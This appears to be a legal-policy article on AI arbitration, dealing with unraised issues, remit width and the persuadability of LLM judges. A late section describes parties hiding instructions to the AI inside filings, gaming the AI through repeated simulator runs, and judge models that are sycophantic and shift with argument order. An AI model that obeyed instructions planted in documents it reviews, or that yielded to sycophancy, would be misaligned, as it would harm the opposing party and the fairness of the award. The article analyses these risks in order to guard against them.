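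The $2,500 fee for a counterclaim, a sixth of the amount at stake, complicates this choice because it gives the owner a reason to present the defects as a defence. Software that relabels them as a counterclaim would then give the owner a claim it chose not to pay for. If the software instead treated a paid counterclaim as a defence, the owner would lose that claim and the final reply that comes with it.

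Party validation should catch many errors that hurt the party doing the checking, but it is less likely to catch errors that help that party. Suppose the owner's submission says, "The builder sent its claim far too late," and the AI summarises this as "The owner contends that the contractual notice deadline bars the claim." The owner had never read the deadline clause, but now has a strong reason to approve the summary.

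An arbitrator who asked the owner what "too late" meant would be clarifying an argument, but here the software supplied the answer for the owner to approve. In *Sineneng-Smith*, the Supreme Court gave no weight to a lawyer's adoption of an argument that judges had suggested, and a click on an approval button deserves no more. If the owner wants to rely on the deadline, it should say so in a submission that the builder can answer. The summary should link each claim to its source passage so that readers can see where it goes beyond what the party said.

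The July release notes also describe some simpler faults. The Association had fixed one that let arbitrators move on to award amounts before giving the required feedback on key issues, and another that let the software use an incomplete issue analysis. An assistant that answers arbitrators' questions about documents had sometimes given the same answer for different documents.

Three relevant faults remained. Sometimes the analysis of key issues or the case summary did not appear, and one page could wrongly indicate that the claimant had filed no position statement. The Association asked users who had these problems to contact it so it could confirm that the arbitrator had all the relevant information. The notes give no frequencies, and such faults are common in new software. But an arbitrator who believes the claimant filed no statement may treat the claimant as absent.

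### What rule R-6(c) leaves open

Rule R-6(c) limits both the AI and the human arbitrator to the "position, argument, and evidence" in the parties' submissions. On its face, this excludes all three unraised points in the builder's file, because neither side took the position that the owner owes $72,000 or argued that the deadline or the licence defeats the claim. The limit still applies if the arbitrator ignores the AI and reads the papers alone.

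The rule is less clear about law. The list of what a submission may contain includes "legal authority" as a separate item, but R-6(c) doesn't repeat it. This could mean that the arbitrator may find any relevant law, as a judge may under *iura novit curia*, or that it may find new cases on the parties' arguments but not supply new arguments. The second reading fits the text better, since a legal theory that nobody put forward is hard to describe as an "argument" included in a submission.

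The American Arbitration Association's own descriptions don't settle whether the AI uses only the law the parties supply. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says the AI "applies law". *The AAA AI Arbitrator* says a good arbitrator applies the "relevant rules and law presented", which suggests the law that the parties supplied. The interview about the system's design mentions models "constrained to defined corpora" and software that retrieves text to support legal reasoning. A defined corpus could be the authorities the parties uploaded or a whole library of statutes and cases. The AI might well come across the licensing law in a library, but if it had only the uploads, it would have to recall that law from training.

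R-6(c) has no exception for rules that the parties cannot waive. If local courts treat the licensing law as public policy, an arbitrator who follows R-6(c) literally could produce an award that those courts refuse to enforce. No rule covers whether an arbitrator may ask the parties for further argument, and R-1(b) lets the Association or the human arbitrator fill such gaps. The arbitrator could therefore ask both sides about the licence, and if either took up the point, it would become part of a submission. The Association has sole authority to interpret its rules and should confirm in a sentence that arbitrators may do this.

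The limit also depends on which papers count as submissions. Under R-6(b), documents from the initial filing become part of a submission only if a party selects them. Suppose the builder uploads the full contract when it files, to show the arbitration clause, and nobody later selects it. Read literally, R-6(c) then excludes the deadline clause from the evidence. The same reading would hurt an owner who makes a good defence in the brief initial response and files nothing afterwards. An arbitrator should be reluctant to ignore a defence just because the owner made it in the initial response.

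New arguments in the last round create the opposite problem, because they can be within the remit and still be unfair to use. The builder's reply may contain further evidence and authority in support of its claim. R-6(c) lets the arbitrator consider them because they are in a submission, but an owner without a counterclaim has no scheduled right to answer. The owner can comment on the AI's summaries, but that is a poor substitute for filing evidence. The arbitrator can use R-1(b) to give the owner another turn, which avoids the mistake made in *CAJ v CAI*, where a new defence came too late for evidence in reply.

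The rules also expressly let the owner add a counterclaim with its main submission, but no equivalent rule lets the builder increase its claim. If the builder found the missing $12,000 after filing, it would have to ask the Association or the arbitrator for permission to add it.

### When one side files nothing

A respondent who ignores the case from the start will usually not end up before the AI Arbitrator, because the submission schedule starts only after the respondent agrees to the procedure. If the contract provides for the Association's arbitration in general terms, the case moves to the Association's ordinary rules. If the respondent accepted the AI procedure in the contract itself, the rules do not make entirely clear whether that is enough to start the schedule.

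The harder situation is when a respondent agrees and then goes silent. The case continues under R-6(d). The rules do not treat silence as an admission, so the builder should still have to prove that the owner owes the money. But under R-6(c), the arbitrator has only one side's position and argument.

The arbitrator can still test the builder's case against the builder's own evidence. If an invoice refers to work on a different house, the arbitrator can reject it without raising a new defence. The arbitrator can also ask for the notice of claim if proper notice is part of what a builder has to prove. If missing the deadline only gives the owner a defence, R-6(c) excludes that defence, even though any competent lawyer would have raised it for the absent owner.

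In such cases, the platform organises the available information and "flags gaps for arbitrator awareness", according to a January update, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2026). Whether this is appropriate depends on what counts as a gap. A note that the owner filed nothing is harmless, and one that the builder has not proved delivery of the materials helps the arbitrator test the claim. But a note that the owner has not invoked the deadline alerts the arbitrator to a defence the owner never raised, which amounts to legal advice for the absent party.

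The update describes flags for the arbitrator but doesn't mention telling the parties. A builder who learned that its proof of delivery was missing could probably supply it the same day. If only the arbitrator sees the flag, the builder may lose because it didn't submit a document it already had. German judges have to prompt parties to fill such gaps, and an AI system could send the same prompt to both sides at almost no cost.

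If the claimant files no submission and there is no counterclaim, the Association closes the case. This is sensible under party presentation, since the arbitrator has nothing to decide.

### The analysis the parties never see

The parties see neither the AI's analysis of the key issues nor its draft award. Courts and arbitrators don't normally show the parties their drafts either, because the side about to lose would argue the case again, and a decision-maker who had circulated a draft might find it harder to change their mind.

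Those reasons are about protecting the arbitrator's own thinking, so they are weaker when a system produces the document by analysing the case before the arbitrator has decided it. If that analysis mentions the lapsed licence, the licence could influence the award without the builder knowing, and the builder would have no reason to produce a renewal certificate.

Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without obvious signs such as hallucinations. In the Quebec case, the arbitrator's invented authorities revealed his reliance on AI. If AI drew on a real document in the file to add a point no party had raised, there would be no such sign.

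The builder has little recourse under the rules afterwards. It can request copies of case documents, except those the Association considers privileged or confidential. It agrees not to call the arbitrator or the Association's staff as witnesses. Within ten business days of the award, it can ask the arbitrator to correct clerical, typographical or calculation errors, but the arbitrator may not otherwise revisit decisions on the claim or counterclaim.

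This last limit also matters for omissions. If the award left out the owner's counterclaim, the UNCITRAL Model Law would let the owner ask for an additional award, but the Association's rules set out no such procedure. The owner could argue that ruling on the counterclaim would not revisit any decision, and that R-1(b) fills the gap. If that argument failed, the owner would probably have to go to court over a $15,000 claim.

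The timetable makes it harder to correct a problem before the award. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback, and the Association may extend this only in "unusual and exceptional circumstances". An arbitrator who first learns of the licence from the AI's analysis therefore has about a week to notice that it is new, write to both sides, read their answers and finish the award. Ignoring the licence, or letting it influence the award without mentioning it, would be quicker.

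Showing the parties the final list of issues, without the analysis or the proposed result, would solve much of this. They could spot a missing counterclaim or an unfamiliar defence, and the arbitrator's reasoning would stay private. The Association already shows them an earlier list, so this would be a small extra step.

### A closed list in Polish procurement appeals

Polish law fixes the list of issues more strictly. Companies that object to how a public body ran a tender can appeal to the National Appeal Chamber. The appeal has to set out their allegations, for example that the body should have rejected the winning bid as abnormally low. Article 555 of Poland's Public Procurement Law bars the Chamber from ruling on allegations that were not in the appeal.

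An appeal suits an AI system that decides one allegation at a time. Each allegation should have one ruling. Failing to rule on an allegation is *infra petita*, and ruling on anything that was not alleged breaks the statutory bar. The Association's rule covers positions, arguments and evidence, which are much harder to count than allegations.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for members of the Chamber. The exam has a multiple-choice test on procurement law and a practical part in which candidates write a judgment. The study tested models including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik, both with and without software that retrieved legal texts.

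The models did well enough on the multiple-choice test, but none passed the written part. Their written answers included invented material, citations to the wrong provisions and weak arguments. When language models graded these answers, their grades often differed from the official examiners'.

The 2025 models are now well behind the best ones, so the failed exam is poor evidence of what a system could do in late 2026. The kinds of error are still instructive, because a closed list of allegations wouldn't prevent them. A model can give exactly one ruling on each allegation and still base a ruling on a provision that doesn't apply, which introduces a legal point that no party had seen.

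It can also be unclear where one allegation ends and the next begins. A company might write that the winner's price was unrealistic and its references were false. Software that treats this as one allegation may rule only on the price. If it splits allegations too finely, it may find a separate breach in a remark the company meant only as background. A statutory bar makes these errors more serious, but someone still has to decide the boundaries.

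### Sorting a complaint before anyone decides it

Triage tools can change the list of issues even earlier. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal offers the Solution Explorer, a free online guide for people who have a dispute and may not know what kind it is. Users answer questions and get legal information based on their answers, along with tools such as template letters. If they can't settle the problem themselves, they can apply to the tribunal.

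The Solution Explorer follows paths that people wrote in advance. Two users who give the same answers should get the same information, and a lawyer can inspect the path to see why. Its mistakes come from the questions it asks. For example, a tenant whose landlord has kept a deposit may describe the problem as an unpaid debt. British Columbia has a separate body for residential tenancy disputes, so if no question asks about the tenancy, the tenant may prepare the wrong claim for the wrong body.

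Systems that learn from past cases make a different kind of mistake. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court developed one called Victor with the University of Brasília. Many appeals to the court raise a question that affects thousands of other cases, and the court groups these questions into numbered themes. Victor identifies the type of each document in an appeal and suggests which themes apply. The theme can determine whether a case goes forward or returns to a lower court to apply the Supreme Federal Court's answer.

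*VICTOR* (Luz de Araujo, de Campos and colleagues, 2020) describes the data behind this work, a set of more than 45,000 appeals totaling about 4.6 million pages. The models classified the appeals by theme better when they used every page, although court experts had expected better results from ignoring the less informative pages.

That result is good for accuracy but a problem for party presentation, because a model that reads everything may pick a theme based on an exhibit or an old judgment in the bundle, even if the appellant argues something else. The label may match what court staff would have chosen and still misdescribe what the appellant is asking for. If an appellant raises two questions and only one matches a known theme, the other could be lost when the case takes the standard route.

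The Association's platform also triages cases, mostly through forms. Users choose between arbitration and the Resolution Simulator, a separate tool that gives one party a non-binding prediction. They then state the issues and the amount. If the form accepts only money claims, the owner's request for a repaired roof never reaches the AI. The Association can also take a case off the platform if it decides the case doesn't fit.

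In a typical case from the *LexIssue* data, losing one item at this stage would remove about a third of the dispute.

### Why timing matters

Showing the builder possible claims before filing differs from having an arbitrator add a claim afterwards, because before filing there is no remit to exceed. The builder can read that unpaid invoices may carry interest, decide whether to ask for it, and include the request in the claim. The owner then sees the request at the start and has the whole procedure to answer it.

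After filing, the owner has prepared for a particular case. If the arbitrator then adds interest, the person who is supposed to judge the claim has made it larger. The information may be the same as it would have been before filing, but it now comes from the decision-maker and helps one side in a live dispute. The German court found grounds to suspect bias because a judge had given a hint to a particular debtor, a suspicion that would not arise from a leaflet explaining limitation to everyone who receives a claim.

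The difference shrinks as pre-filing tools become more specific. An AI that reads the owner's contract and reports that the builder missed the deadline gives much the same help as the judge's hint. The AI's report is easier to justify because the owner could have got the same advice from a lawyer, and because the builder will see the defence in the owner's response. But the body that runs the tool should keep it separate from the system that decides the case. If the AI Arbitrator could see that the owner had been told about the deadline and chosen not to raise it, the arbitrator would have information that the builder did not.

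Omissions are more dangerous before filing than after it. If an award omits the owner's counterclaim, the owner can point to the submission that contained it. But an owner may never file a counterclaim if the triage tool doesn't mention that one is possible. No court will then find the award *infra petita*, because the arbitrator was never asked to decide the counterclaim, and a review of the file won't reveal the loss.

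A pre-filing tool should show too many options rather than too few, and let the user discard the irrelevant ones. Once the case has started, the software should keep to what the parties filed and mark any addition as its own. It should also keep the user's original description next to whatever category it assigns. A human who reads "the roof leaks and I want it fixed" beside the label "money claim, $15,000" can see that the label leaves out the request for a repair.

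## Accuracy and manipulation under narrow and wide remits

An AI system can record the parties' issues perfectly and still help produce a wrong award if the parties left out something that mattered. An arbitrator with a narrow remit decides only on the points the parties raised, while one with a wide remit may also use any other material point in the file. The wide remit lets the arbitrator use more information, but since the 1980s economists have offered reasons to doubt that this makes awards more accurate. Some of those reasons assume that a neutral investigator knows no more than the parties or has little motive to search, and AI weakens both assumptions.

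### What an arbitrator can learn from silence

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone. In the model, the lone investigator is on average as well informed as the parties. Emons and Fluet (2016), in *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, explain that Shin's arbitrator must rule for one side, the parties want opposite results, and showing evidence costs them nothing. But a party may have no evidence, so the arbitrator can't tell whether a silent party is hiding something.

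Shin proved that the adversarial procedure is strictly better under these assumptions. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, the rule for who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If the arbitrator puts the burden on the right party, the arbitrator learns something even when neither side proves anything.

In an invented example, a builder and an owner disagree about whether the owner ordered an extra wall, and at the start both answers are equally likely. The builder keeps careful records, so it has proof of the true answer 80% of the time. The owner has proof 40% of the time. Each side shows its proof only if that helps its own case.

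If the owner ordered the wall, the builder proves it 80% of the time, and the arbitrator sees no proof the other 20%. If the owner did not order it, the owner proves this 40% of the time, and the arbitrator sees no proof the other 60%. An absence of proof is therefore three times as likely when the owner is right, so an arbitrator who sees no proof should rule for the owner. In legal terms, the builder bears the burden of proof. The arbitrator is then wrong only when the builder is right but can't prove it, which happens in 10% of all cases.

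Now suppose the arbitrator investigates alone and finds proof 60% of the time, the average of the two parties' chances. In the other 40% of cases the arbitrator has to guess and is wrong half the time, so 20% of all decisions are wrong. The arbitrator does worse alone because an arbitrator has no reason to hide anything, so a failed search gives no clue about who is right.

In a working-paper version with the same title, Shin (1996) traced the result to increasing returns from a party's information. In the example, raising the builder's chance of having proof from 80% to 90% would halve the errors, while raising the owner's from 40% to 50% would not affect them. One very well-informed party is better than two moderately informed ones. If each party had a 60% chance of having proof, the adversarial procedure would have no advantage in this simplified version.

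Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, reached an even more optimistic result. As Emons and Fluet summarise it, a sceptical decision-maker can get the whole truth from a single party if reporting is free. Suppose the owner knows what the defects cost to repair and can prove it. If the arbitrator takes silence to mean the repairs cost nothing, every owner with a real repair bill will produce it. This works only if the arbitrator knows that the owner could have produced a bill. Emons and Fluet (2019) point out that the argument fails when a party may have no hard evidence, and that an opponent is useful in that case.

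Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued in *Advocates* that one investigator working for both sides may have too little reason to look for evidence. Evidence for one side can cancel out evidence for the other, and an investigator whose reward depends on changing the decision then gets nothing for the extra work, whereas an advocate who wants to win keeps looking.

Later models are less favourable to party-led procedures. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition* (Kim, 2014), advocates also work harder than a judge would, but the inquisitorial judge does better if communication problems between the advocates and the court are serious enough. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compares a court that relies on each side's most favourable evidence with a neutral investigator who averages all the evidence, and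 finds that neither is always better.

Human decision-makers may not draw the inferences that Shin's result depends on. Block and Parker (2000) tested the prediction in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, and their participants did not reason as the model assumes. Those who decided under an adversarial procedure had a stronger tendency to split the money equally. An AI arbitrator could draw the inferences consistently, but it would have to estimate how likely each party was to have evidence, and real case files don't contain figures like 80% and 40%.

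### When searching the file is cheap

Dewatripont and Tirole's argument is much weaker when applied to software, which can look for evidence on both sides with little extra work. An AI arbitrator may also read the file more thoroughly than either party does. The invented wall dispute shows how much this could matter.

| Who looks for proof | Ruling if nobody finds any | Wrong decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
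| The parties only | For the owner | 10% |
| The arbitrator only, succeeding 60% of the time | A guess | 20% |
| The arbitrator only, succeeding 80% of the time | A guess | 10% |
| The parties first, then an arbitrator who succeeds 60% of the time | For the owner | 4% |

The combined procedure does best because the arbitrator learns from the parties' silence and then searches too. But the 4% figure depends on the AI being just as likely to find proof when the builder has none, which is doubtful. If the owner ordered the wall over the phone, the file probably contains no record for the AI to find.

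The figure also depends on the builder preparing just as carefully when it knows the AI will search. If the builder's own chance of having proof fell from 80% to 50%, the error rate would return to 10%. A wide remit could therefore lose its advantage if parties left their preparation to the arbitrator.

A party's silence can also be evidence about a point that the AI has found. Suppose that 30% of owners like the one in the builder's file have waived the deadline, and that the rest would invoke it if they had read the contract. If 90% of owners read their contracts, there is about an 81% chance that an owner who says nothing has waived the deadline. An AI that applied the deadline without telling the parties would then be wrong in about four out of five such cases. If only 20% of owners read their contracts, the chance of a waiver falls to about 35%, and ignoring the deadline would be wrong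 in most cases.

The AI can't tell from the contract which kind of owner it is dealing with, so asking both sides about the point improves accuracy more than finding it does.

Even parties who have evidence may not present it if doing so costs more than they expect to gain. Emons and Fluet added a reporting cost to the earlier models and allowed the decision-maker to choose any amount. Suppose the arbitrator would award the owner $7,500 for defects without further evidence, and an expert report costs either side $2,000. If the true repair cost is between $5,500 and $9,500, neither side would gain more than the report costs. Cheap AI tools could narrow this range by helping parties organise their evidence.

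Emons and Fluet found that an active decision-maker can sometimes improve matters by refusing to hear one party, which puts the burden on the other. An arbitrator who did that would breach the right to be heard. But their decision-maker can also announce in advance what will happen if nobody provides evidence, as long as the announcement is credible. An AI arbitrator could do this for every issue the parties have raised, without suggesting new ones.

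### How much the advocates matter

If an arbitrator relies on the parties' arguments, a better advocate may win a case that should have gone the other way. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how far advocates influenced AI judges' decisions. They used 15 cases in which appeal judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A dissent suggests that competent lawyers could decide the case either way, so the experiment did not measure whether the AI judges' decisions were right.

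The language models GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, making 1,200 arguments in total. Suttle and Lillis then tested 20 judge configurations, many of which differed only in how much reasoning the model did. In each of about 24,000 trials, a judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates.

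The advocates appeared at random on either side of each case, so against a judge who ignored the arguments, each advocate would win about half the time. For any two advocates, a judge's persuadability is

*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won against the other, and *n* is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other wins 25, *p* is 50/200, or 0.25. It ranges from 0, when they win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins. Adding 0.5 gives the stronger advocate's win rate.

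Every judge could be persuaded to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, *p* ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

A low score can be a bad sign, because a judge that can't tell a strong argument from a weak one will also let both advocates win about equally often. Suttle and Lillis ran two more tests to distinguish good and bad reasons for a low score. In one, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they asked each judge to decide without any arguments, then gave it a single argument for the opposite result.

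| Judge | Stronger advocate's win rate in the most lopsided pairing | Decisions that changed when the order was reversed | Decisions that changed after one opposing argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

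(The win rates come from trials in which the advocates had seen only the facts and the legal question. For the other two tests, Suttle and Lillis had to replace Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro.)

GPT-5-nano looks like the most independent judge in the first column but the least reliable in the other two. When the order was reversed, it changed its decisions more often than random choice would have. The larger closed models were much harder to sway with a one-sided argument, so their lower persuadability probably does reflect independent judgment.

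The order effects are a serious problem for any system that decides disputes, since whose argument comes first has no legal relevance. Three of the judges significantly favoured the first position and five the second. Other judges had no consistent preference but still changed their answers when the order changed. Almost all the judges' answers varied more than when Suttle and Lillis repeatedly asked for a decision without arguments.

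With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed its decision 55% of the time when it could see its earlier decision and the opposing argument came as a reply, compared with 11% when the argument appeared alone. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which largely disappears when two users want opposite things. An AI arbitrator loses the protection of having two opposing users when a respondent goes silent and only the claimant comments on its summaries.

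Earlier experiments mostly had one persuader and tested whether a model changed its answer. A 2024 system called AgentsCourt included a debate between the parties, but Suttle and Lillis note that its developers didn't evaluate how the quality of the arguments affected the result. Suttle and Lillis's own study has no human judges, so it doesn't show whether AI is easier or harder to sway than a person. Newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested and may be steadier. But reversing the order changed some decisions by every judge in the study, so anyone who deploys a newer model should repeat that test.

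### Missing points or better rhetoric

A stronger advocate can win by finding a point the other side missed or by presenting the same points better. An arbitrator with a wide remit can supply the missing point, but the wide remit does much less to help a party that raised all its points and argued them badly.

Suttle and Lillis tried to separate the two effects. The advocates always saw the facts and the legal question, and for half of the arguments they also saw a summary of what the real lawyers had argued. If the weaker advocates were losing mainly because they had missed good points, this summary should have closed much of the gap.

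It closed very little. Average persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount. Suttle and Lillis then made the same model argue against itself, with only one version seeing a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. That version won more often in all eight contests, which paired two advocates with four judges. GPT-4o gained more from the summary, winning 56% to 68% of the time, than GPT-5.1, which won 51% to 59%, as one would expect if weaker advocates miss more points. Only one of the eight results was statistically significant alone, and the contests used the same 15 cases, so together they are weaker evidence than eight independent wins would be.

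Two other results suggest that legal content, as well as style, influenced the judges. First, they were usually less persuadable in the Irish cases than in the American ones, although the variation between countries was significant in only 13 of 40 comparisons. Models probably know less Irish law, and the country should have made little difference if only style mattered. Second, advocates did better when their main argument concerned the wording of a legal text than when it concerned the text's purpose, although this may be because advocates fall back on purpose when the wording is against them.

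Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate put it last. The AI judges apparently responded to something that these human readers didn't value.

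Supplying missing points may add more to accuracy than these results suggest. The cases were close, with respectable arguments on both sides, and the judges worked from short summaries in which someone had already picked out the important facts. None involved anything like a missed deadline deep in a contract. All 20 judges also had, in effect, a wide remit on law, because they were instructed to use their own legal knowledge. They may therefore have supplied some of the missing points themselves, which would make an advocate who supplied them look less valuable. A direct test would give the same files to judges with narrow and wide instructions, and would include files where a point neither party raised determines the right answer.

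### What a narrow remit lets parties get away with

Under a narrow remit, a party can gain by leaving something out, provided the other side misses it too. The builder can, without lying, describe its invoices and never mention when it gave notice of its claim. An arbitrator who considers only the parties' arguments then won't check whether the notice met the deadline.

The burden of proof is the main protection against this tactic. If the builder has to prove that it gave timely notice, staying silent doesn't help it. So a narrow remit works better when the law puts the burden on the party most likely to have the evidence, which here is the builder, since it should have a copy of its own notice.

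Leaving an issue out of a case is more dangerous when both parties want it left out. The economic models assume that the parties have opposite interests, so one will reveal whatever the other hides. But if the owner is close to bankruptcy and the builder is a friend, they could arbitrate an inflated claim that the owner barely contests. The builder could then use the award to take money that would otherwise go to genuine creditors. Parties can also leave out outsiders' interests without conspiring, as in *Eco Swiss*, where neither party raised competition law.

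A wide remit helps only if the file contains some sign of the problem, and colluding parties choose what goes into the file. An AI might notice that the same person signed the invoices and the cheques, but it can't notice a document that both sides withheld. An arbitrator who suspects collusion would need the power to ask for more documents, which goes beyond permission to use what is already in the file.

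A rich party can also outspend a poor one. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that the adversarial procedure can deliver a given level of justice at lower social cost. But each side's wealth limits what it can investigate, so the procedure may not deliver the right level of justice and can create large inequalities. In an experiment by Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022), participants spent less on litigation under an inquisitorial system but also settled fewer cases.

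The persuadability figures give a rough estimate of what better advocacy is worth. In a close case over $60,000, raising a party's chance of winning from 50% to 63% is worth about $7,800, and raising it to 90% is worth about $24,000. Either gain would justify paying for a better advocate. But the strong and weak advocates in the experiment were both commercial language models, and upgrading from one to the other costs far less than hiring a better lawyer. Cheap AI could therefore reduce this advantage if both sides use it, although unequal representation would still raise questions of fairness.

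### What a wide remit lets parties and operators do

With a wide remit, a party can put a hint in the file without making an argument. Suppose the owner attaches a printout from the licence register as one of 60 exhibits and never mentions it. An AI that reads every exhibit may find the printout and let it affect the draft award, while the builder doesn't know it needs to reply.

Burying hints gains the owner nothing under a strictly narrow remit, because neither side has argued that the licence lapsed. It also gains little if the arbitrator has to put every new point to both parties, since the builder can then respond, which the owner wanted to prevent. It helps mainly when the arbitrator has a wide remit and can rely on a point without telling the parties.

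Notice and comment creates a smaller problem, because a party that wants delay could fill its exhibits with marginal points and force the arbitrator to write about each one. Writing only about material points limits this problem, and the arbitrator can ask a party that files 60 exhibits to explain why each is relevant.

A filing might also contain instructions to the AI that have no value as evidence, perhaps in a form that a human reader wouldn't notice. This can happen under any remit, because even an AI with a narrow remit has to read the submissions. A wide remit makes the problem worse because the AI reads more material that nobody has discussed, and because an unexpected conclusion looks less suspicious when the AI is supposed to find new points. Whatever its remit, the AI should treat everything in a filing as material to assess and never as a command.

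The people who configure the system gain power too, because they decide which kinds of unraised point the AI looks for, how important a point has to be before the AI reports it, and which laws it can search. An AI that looks for missed deadlines but not for unfair clauses could be right every time it reports something and still favour the companies that write the contracts. A customer who saw only their own award could not notice the pattern.

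*Decision Rules and Optimal Delegation of Information Acquisition* (Palumbo, 2000) helps to explain why it is risky to let an AI arbitrator both find its own points and have wide discretion over how to use them. In Palumbo's model, the designer of a legal system can't tell whether a judge is biased. The designer can either give the judge wide discretion but leave the evidence to the parties, who will notice an abuse and complain, or give the judge strict rules and a neutral investigator. An AI arbitrator with both powers is constrained neither by the parties' control of the evidence nor by strict rules.

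In Palumbo's model, whether the designer should let the parties do the searching depends on how often a search succeeds. If searches usually succeed, the parties can manipulate very little by hiding evidence, so the designer should let them search. This suggests using AI to help the parties search, rather than to give the arbitrator a wide remit. A tool that can find the missed deadline for the arbitrator can also find it for the owner, who can then decide whether to raise it. That wouldn't help against collusion, or when one party can't use the tool.

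Under a narrow remit, the operator can still influence awards by choosing which model judges. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, changing only the judge could raise the stronger advocate's win rate from 63% to about 90%. A company that can afford the best advocate would therefore gain from an arbitration service that uses a highly persuadable model, even if that model considered only the parties' arguments. But a narrow remit leaves the operator fewer settings to adjust, and it lets the loser compare the award with the arguments both sides made.

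### Rehearsing in front of the same AI

The American Arbitration Association says its Resolution Simulator, a prediction tool for a single party, helps with planning, case assessment and settlement preparation. According to the law firm Dechert, the simulator uses the same AI reasoning as the AI Arbitrator, and parties can use it to "trial-run their dispute packages". Dechert also advises parties to make their submissions easy for AI to read, with clear headings, logically ordered exhibits and concise position statements.

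Much of this rehearsal is harmless or useful. A builder that learns its evidence is weak may settle, and a clearly organised submission helps everyone. Lawyers have long rehearsed cases in front of colleagues or hired arbitrators, but those people don't decide the real case. The simulator's reasoning resembles that of the system that will draft the award.

Suppose the builder tries 20 versions of its statement and files the one that does best. If the results differed only by chance, that version would be no more likely than the others to succeed in the real case. Rehearsal works only if the AI has stable preferences that have little to do with the merits. Suttle and Lillis found signs of such preferences, which varied by model. All four Qwen configurations favoured the side that made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer. General advice about writing for AI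 is therefore less useful than practice on the right model.

Real arbitration would weaken the effect, because the opponent files its own submission and a human arbitrator reviews the draft. It is not yet known how much of the advantage would remain.

Rehearsal could also make it safer for a party to leave out unfavorable pages. The builder could run the simulator once with the whole contract and once with only the pages on price and payment. If the AI mentions the missed deadline only when it sees the whole contract, the builder knows which version to file. A wide remit doesn't protect the owner here, because the AI can't raise a clause it hasn't seen. The owner could file the missing pages, but an owner who hasn't read the contract is unlikely to do so. An arbitration body could prevent this by requiring the claimant to file the complete contract and making all of it part of the record.

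Using a different model for the simulator would make rehearsal less effective, but it would also make the simulator worse at predicting the result, which is its purpose. Limiting the number of runs would do less harm to honest users. The arbitration system could also analyse each case twice, reversing the order of the parties the second time, and alert the human arbitrator whenever the results differ. Even the most consistent judges in Suttle and Lillis's test would have triggered that alert in about one trial in nine.

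## Consent, equal treatment and public acceptance

An owner who has to pay the builder $45,000 may think the award is wrong and still accept it, because the arbitrator had authority to make it and reached it fairly. Lawyers call such a decision legitimate, but they disagree about what makes it so. Their answers have different implications for whether an arbitrator should decide points that neither party raised.

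### Taking part in the decision

The American legal philosopher Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, argued that adjudication differs from other ways of making decisions in how the affected people take part. Citizens take part in an election by voting, whereas the parties to a case present proofs and reasoned arguments, which the institution guarantees someone will consider. A judge at a livestock show may be perfectly impartial but doesn't have to listen to the farmers. Fuller added that a decision reached through argument must itself meet the test of reason, which nobody demands of a vote.

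An arbitrator that relies on the lapsed licence without telling the parties fails this test, because the builder spent the whole case arguing about something else. But Fuller's test doesn't require the parties to choose the issues. A builder who receives a letter about the licence, and has time to answer it, can argue about it as fully as if the owner had raised it. So Fuller's account supports notice and comment more than it supports a narrow remit.

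The comparative lawyer Mirjan Damaška distinguished "reactive" states, which use their courts to resolve conflicts, from "activist" states, which use them to carry out policies. A judge who only has to end a conflict has little reason to look for points that nobody disputes, whereas one who has to carry out a policy can't ignore a relevant point just because neither party raised it.

Both aims can appear in one case. The builder's missed deadline matters only to the conflict between builder and owner, while a licensing law that protects the public serves a policy. The European consumer cases put policy first for one type of contract. No legislature has told a private arbitration body which policies to pursue, so if its AI looks for points of public policy, those points should come from statutes and court decisions, not from the operator's ideas about good policy.

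### What the parties agreed to

The consent argument for a narrow remit is that an arbitrator has only the authority the parties gave it. They gave it authority to decide their dispute, and a point that neither of them raised is not in dispute, so the arbitrator may not decide it.

The last step is weak because two companies that send "all disputes under this contract" to an arbitrator under local law may well expect the arbitrator to apply that law, including the parts neither of them cites. They could also expressly agree to a wide remit. So consent is a reason to follow the agreement, but it doesn't help much when the agreement doesn't mention unraised points. *Contract and Procedure*, an article that draws on a database of credit card contracts, explores how far arbitrators may fill such gaps.

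The timing of consent also matters. According to Quinn Emanuel, parties can agree to use the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator before or after a dispute arises.

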